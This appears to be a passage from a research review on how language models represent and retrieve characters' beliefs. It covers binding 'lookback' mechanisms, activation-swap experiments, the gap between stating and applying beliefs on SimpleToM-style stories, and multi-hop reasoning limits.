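In the test stories, two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Carla believes the cup holds coffee, but if Bob couldn't see her fill it, the right answer for him is "unknown".

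The model solves this with what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It keeps one copy of a reference with a piece of information and puts another copy where it will later need that information. It then matches the two copies to retrieve the information, much like matching the halves of a cloakroom ticket to retrieve a coat.

1. In layers 20–34, the model marks people and objects by order of appearance. Bob and the jar are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
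2. In layers 33–38, the token for each drink holds copies of the markers for its person and object, along with a marker of its own. "Coffee" is now tied to the second person and the second object.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their markers reach the last token. Matching them with those on "coffee" retrieves only the drink's marker, meaning "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that marker to fetch the word "coffee" itself.

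An experiment by Prakash and colleagues supports the idea that the model retrieves "second drink" before "coffee". They ran the model on another story, in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, and copied the last token's activity from that run into the run on the original story. If the copied activity held the word "tea", the model should now answer "tea". If it held only "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories.

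With swaps in layers 34–52, the model answered "beer". With swaps after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. An association between Carla and particular drinks is very unlikely to produce this pattern.

Another set of stories includes sentences about who can see whom, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model then uses a third lookback to bring what Carla did into its answer about Bob. The researchers tested this by taking stories in which Bob couldn't see Carla and swapping in activity from versions in which he could. Swapping only the activity at the sentences about who could see whom, in layers 10–23, changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Swapping only the activity at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, only both swaps together worked, as we would expect if each carried half of a ticket. This lookback probably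 retrieves Carla's marker, but that is less certain.

Prakash and colleagues found evidence of the same mechanism in two other models and in BigToM's stories. However, they analysed only examples that the model answered correctly, and they didn't ask what Bob or Carla would do. Their own stories also specify who can see whom, whereas SimpleToM's readers must infer that Mary can't see the mould.

### Choosing between belief and reality

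A model that holds both a belief and a fact also has to select the one the question calls for. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that models represent the two colours in much the same way. A separate part of the activity, at the point where the model reads the question, determines which colour the model gives.

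The researchers took this part from a text about a belief that another object was a different colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would otherwise have answered with the cup's real colour. In every case, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the cup was, never the colour from the other text. So the insertion changed whether the model used the real colour or the one Anna believed, without supplying a colour itself.

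When the question mentioned neither belief nor reality ("The cup is..."), the models correctly gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. But a behaviour question doesn't mention belief either, so if models treat it the same way, they will predict that Mary acts as if she knows about the mould. Steele and colleagues say they didn't test predictions of action.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, had an AI system run related experiments on the much smaller Pythia-1B. For example, one prompt stated that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head cut the model's accuracy on people's beliefs from 86% to 34%. Switching off a few others cut its accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% but raised its accuracy on beliefs to 100%, as if the two answers were competing. But Los Angeles is the only city in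 the prompt, so the first head may just copy whatever the prompt mentions. Steele and colleagues avoided this problem by including both colours.

### Is the belief retrieved only on request?

These results suggest a hypothesis about the explicit-to-applied gap. While reading, a model may store the information it needs to work out a character's belief without actually working it out. A question about the belief makes the model look up that information, but a question about action may not, in which case the model answers from the facts of the story. This would explain why a model can say that Mary doesn't know about the mould and then predict that she will report it. It also fits the large effect of reminders on predictions.

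Some models probably track beliefs even when they aren't asked about them. In Ackerman's team game, the models only had to choose an action, but extra changes in what people knew still lowered their scores.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking a model the awareness and behaviour questions about the same SimpleToM story and comparing its activity on the two. Llama-3.1-405B would be a good choice because Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in it, and a reminder greatly improved its predictions on SimpleToM. The researchers would first use a probe to check whether the model represented Mary's ignorance during the behaviour question, then swap in activity from the awareness question.

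| Explanation | Is her ignorance present during the behaviour question? | Does the swap correct the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| The model retrieves it only on request | No, or only weakly | Yes |
| The model retrieves it but doesn't connect it to action | Yes | Probably not |
| The model can't predict what an uninformed person will do | Either is possible | No |

The swap would need controls, since it might carry over the answer "no" instead of Mary's ignorance. One control would be to use activity from a story in which Mary *does* know about the mould, which should have the opposite effect. The researchers could also swap in the other direction. If activity from the behaviour question made the model answer that Mary knew about the mould, the model would be treating her as informed rather than just failing to consider what she knows.

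### "Thinks" and "goes to get"

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest is in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026). The researchers gave 17 open models stories in which somebody moves an object. The main character sees the move in half of the stories and misses it in the other half. Each story ended either with "X thinks the book is in the", which tests belief, or with "X goes to get the book from the", which tests behaviour. The researchers then compared the probabilities of the two locations.

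The table shows percentage accuracy for three sizes of OLMo 2, before any training to follow instructions. The averages cover both true and false beliefs.

| Ending | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thinks", false belief | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| "Goes to get", false belief | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| "Thinks", true belief | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |
| "Goes to get", true belief | 100.0 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
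| "Thinks", average | 62.5 | 56.3 | 66.7 |
| "Goes to get", average | 52.1 | 71.9 | 79.2 |

On false beliefs alone, all three models show a gap between belief and behaviour. But the two larger models do so well with "thinks" partly because they assume the character is mistaken, even when she saw everything. When true beliefs are counted too, these two models do better on behaviour than on belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this assumption from ordinary usage, since people tend to say someone "thinks" something when it may be untrue, and "knows" it otherwise.

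They also measured the average difference in internal activity between the two endings and added it to the "goes to get" stories, using a version of the 7B model trained to follow instructions. This improved its answers about false beliefs but harmed those about true ones. The added activity seems to have acted more like a hint that the character was wrong than a cue to look up the character's belief, which shouldn't have harmed answers about true beliefs. But an average over many stories contains little information about any particular character, so the result doesn't rule out the retrieval hypothesis. Swapping activity within a single story would be a better test.

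Two other experiments suggest that models can separate what they report from what they use, although neither involves a character's belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave a small model a rule under which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing one part of the model's activity always changed the colour it reported but never the recipient it named. Changing another part always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. In a second model, the separation was only partial. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained one probe to detect that a task required a tool and another to detect that the model was about to use one. Just before the model acted, the two probes used almost unrelated directions in its activity. This is weaker evidence,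 because earlier layers could have already used the information that a tool was needed to determine whether the model would use one.

### Two steps in one pass

Another possible explanation is that the behaviour question requires more steps. The model has to work out that Mary doesn't know about the mould, then use that to predict what she will do. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both in a single pass through its layers, and finish the first step early enough for later layers to use the result. In Llama-3-70B, the answer to a question about Carla's belief reaches the last token only around layer 56 of 80, which might leave too few layers for a further step.

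Language models have a similar problem with factual questions. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for cases in which a model can answer each part of a question but not the whole. For instance, a model may correctly identify a novel's author and, when asked separately, that author's birthplace, but fail when asked where the novel's author was born. Press and colleagues found that the gap didn't shrink as models grew.

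*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) suggests why. In Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, it found substantial evidence of the first step but only moderate evidence of the second. Larger models were better only at the first step. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), other researchers have since found that even when a model retrieves the linking fact (the author's name, in this example), its later layers often don't use it.

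A model's success at combining two facts also depends on what links them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), the best models that knew both facts combined them over 80% of the time when the link was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Training helps only to a limited extent. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a model trained on invented biographies that answered 97% of one-step questions correctly but almost no two-step ones. Adding two-step material to its training helped it answer new questions about the people in that material, but never about anyone else.

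The comparison with Mary is imperfect, because these studies are mostly about facts that a model learned in training, while everything about Mary is in the prompt. The two-step account also fits SimpleToM's behaviour results poorly. A hint about awareness corrected many of Llama-3.1-405B's predictions, but general written reasoning didn't help, even though it removes the single-pass limit. So the model could usually complete both steps in one pass once the hint directed it to what Mary knew. However, the hint came before the story, so the model may have worked out her ignorance while reading and had only one step left when it reached the question.

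The two-step account fits the judgment questions better, since on those the same hint helped Llama a lot only when the model could also reason in writing. Judging Mary takes at least one more step, and the model seems to need to write some of the steps down.
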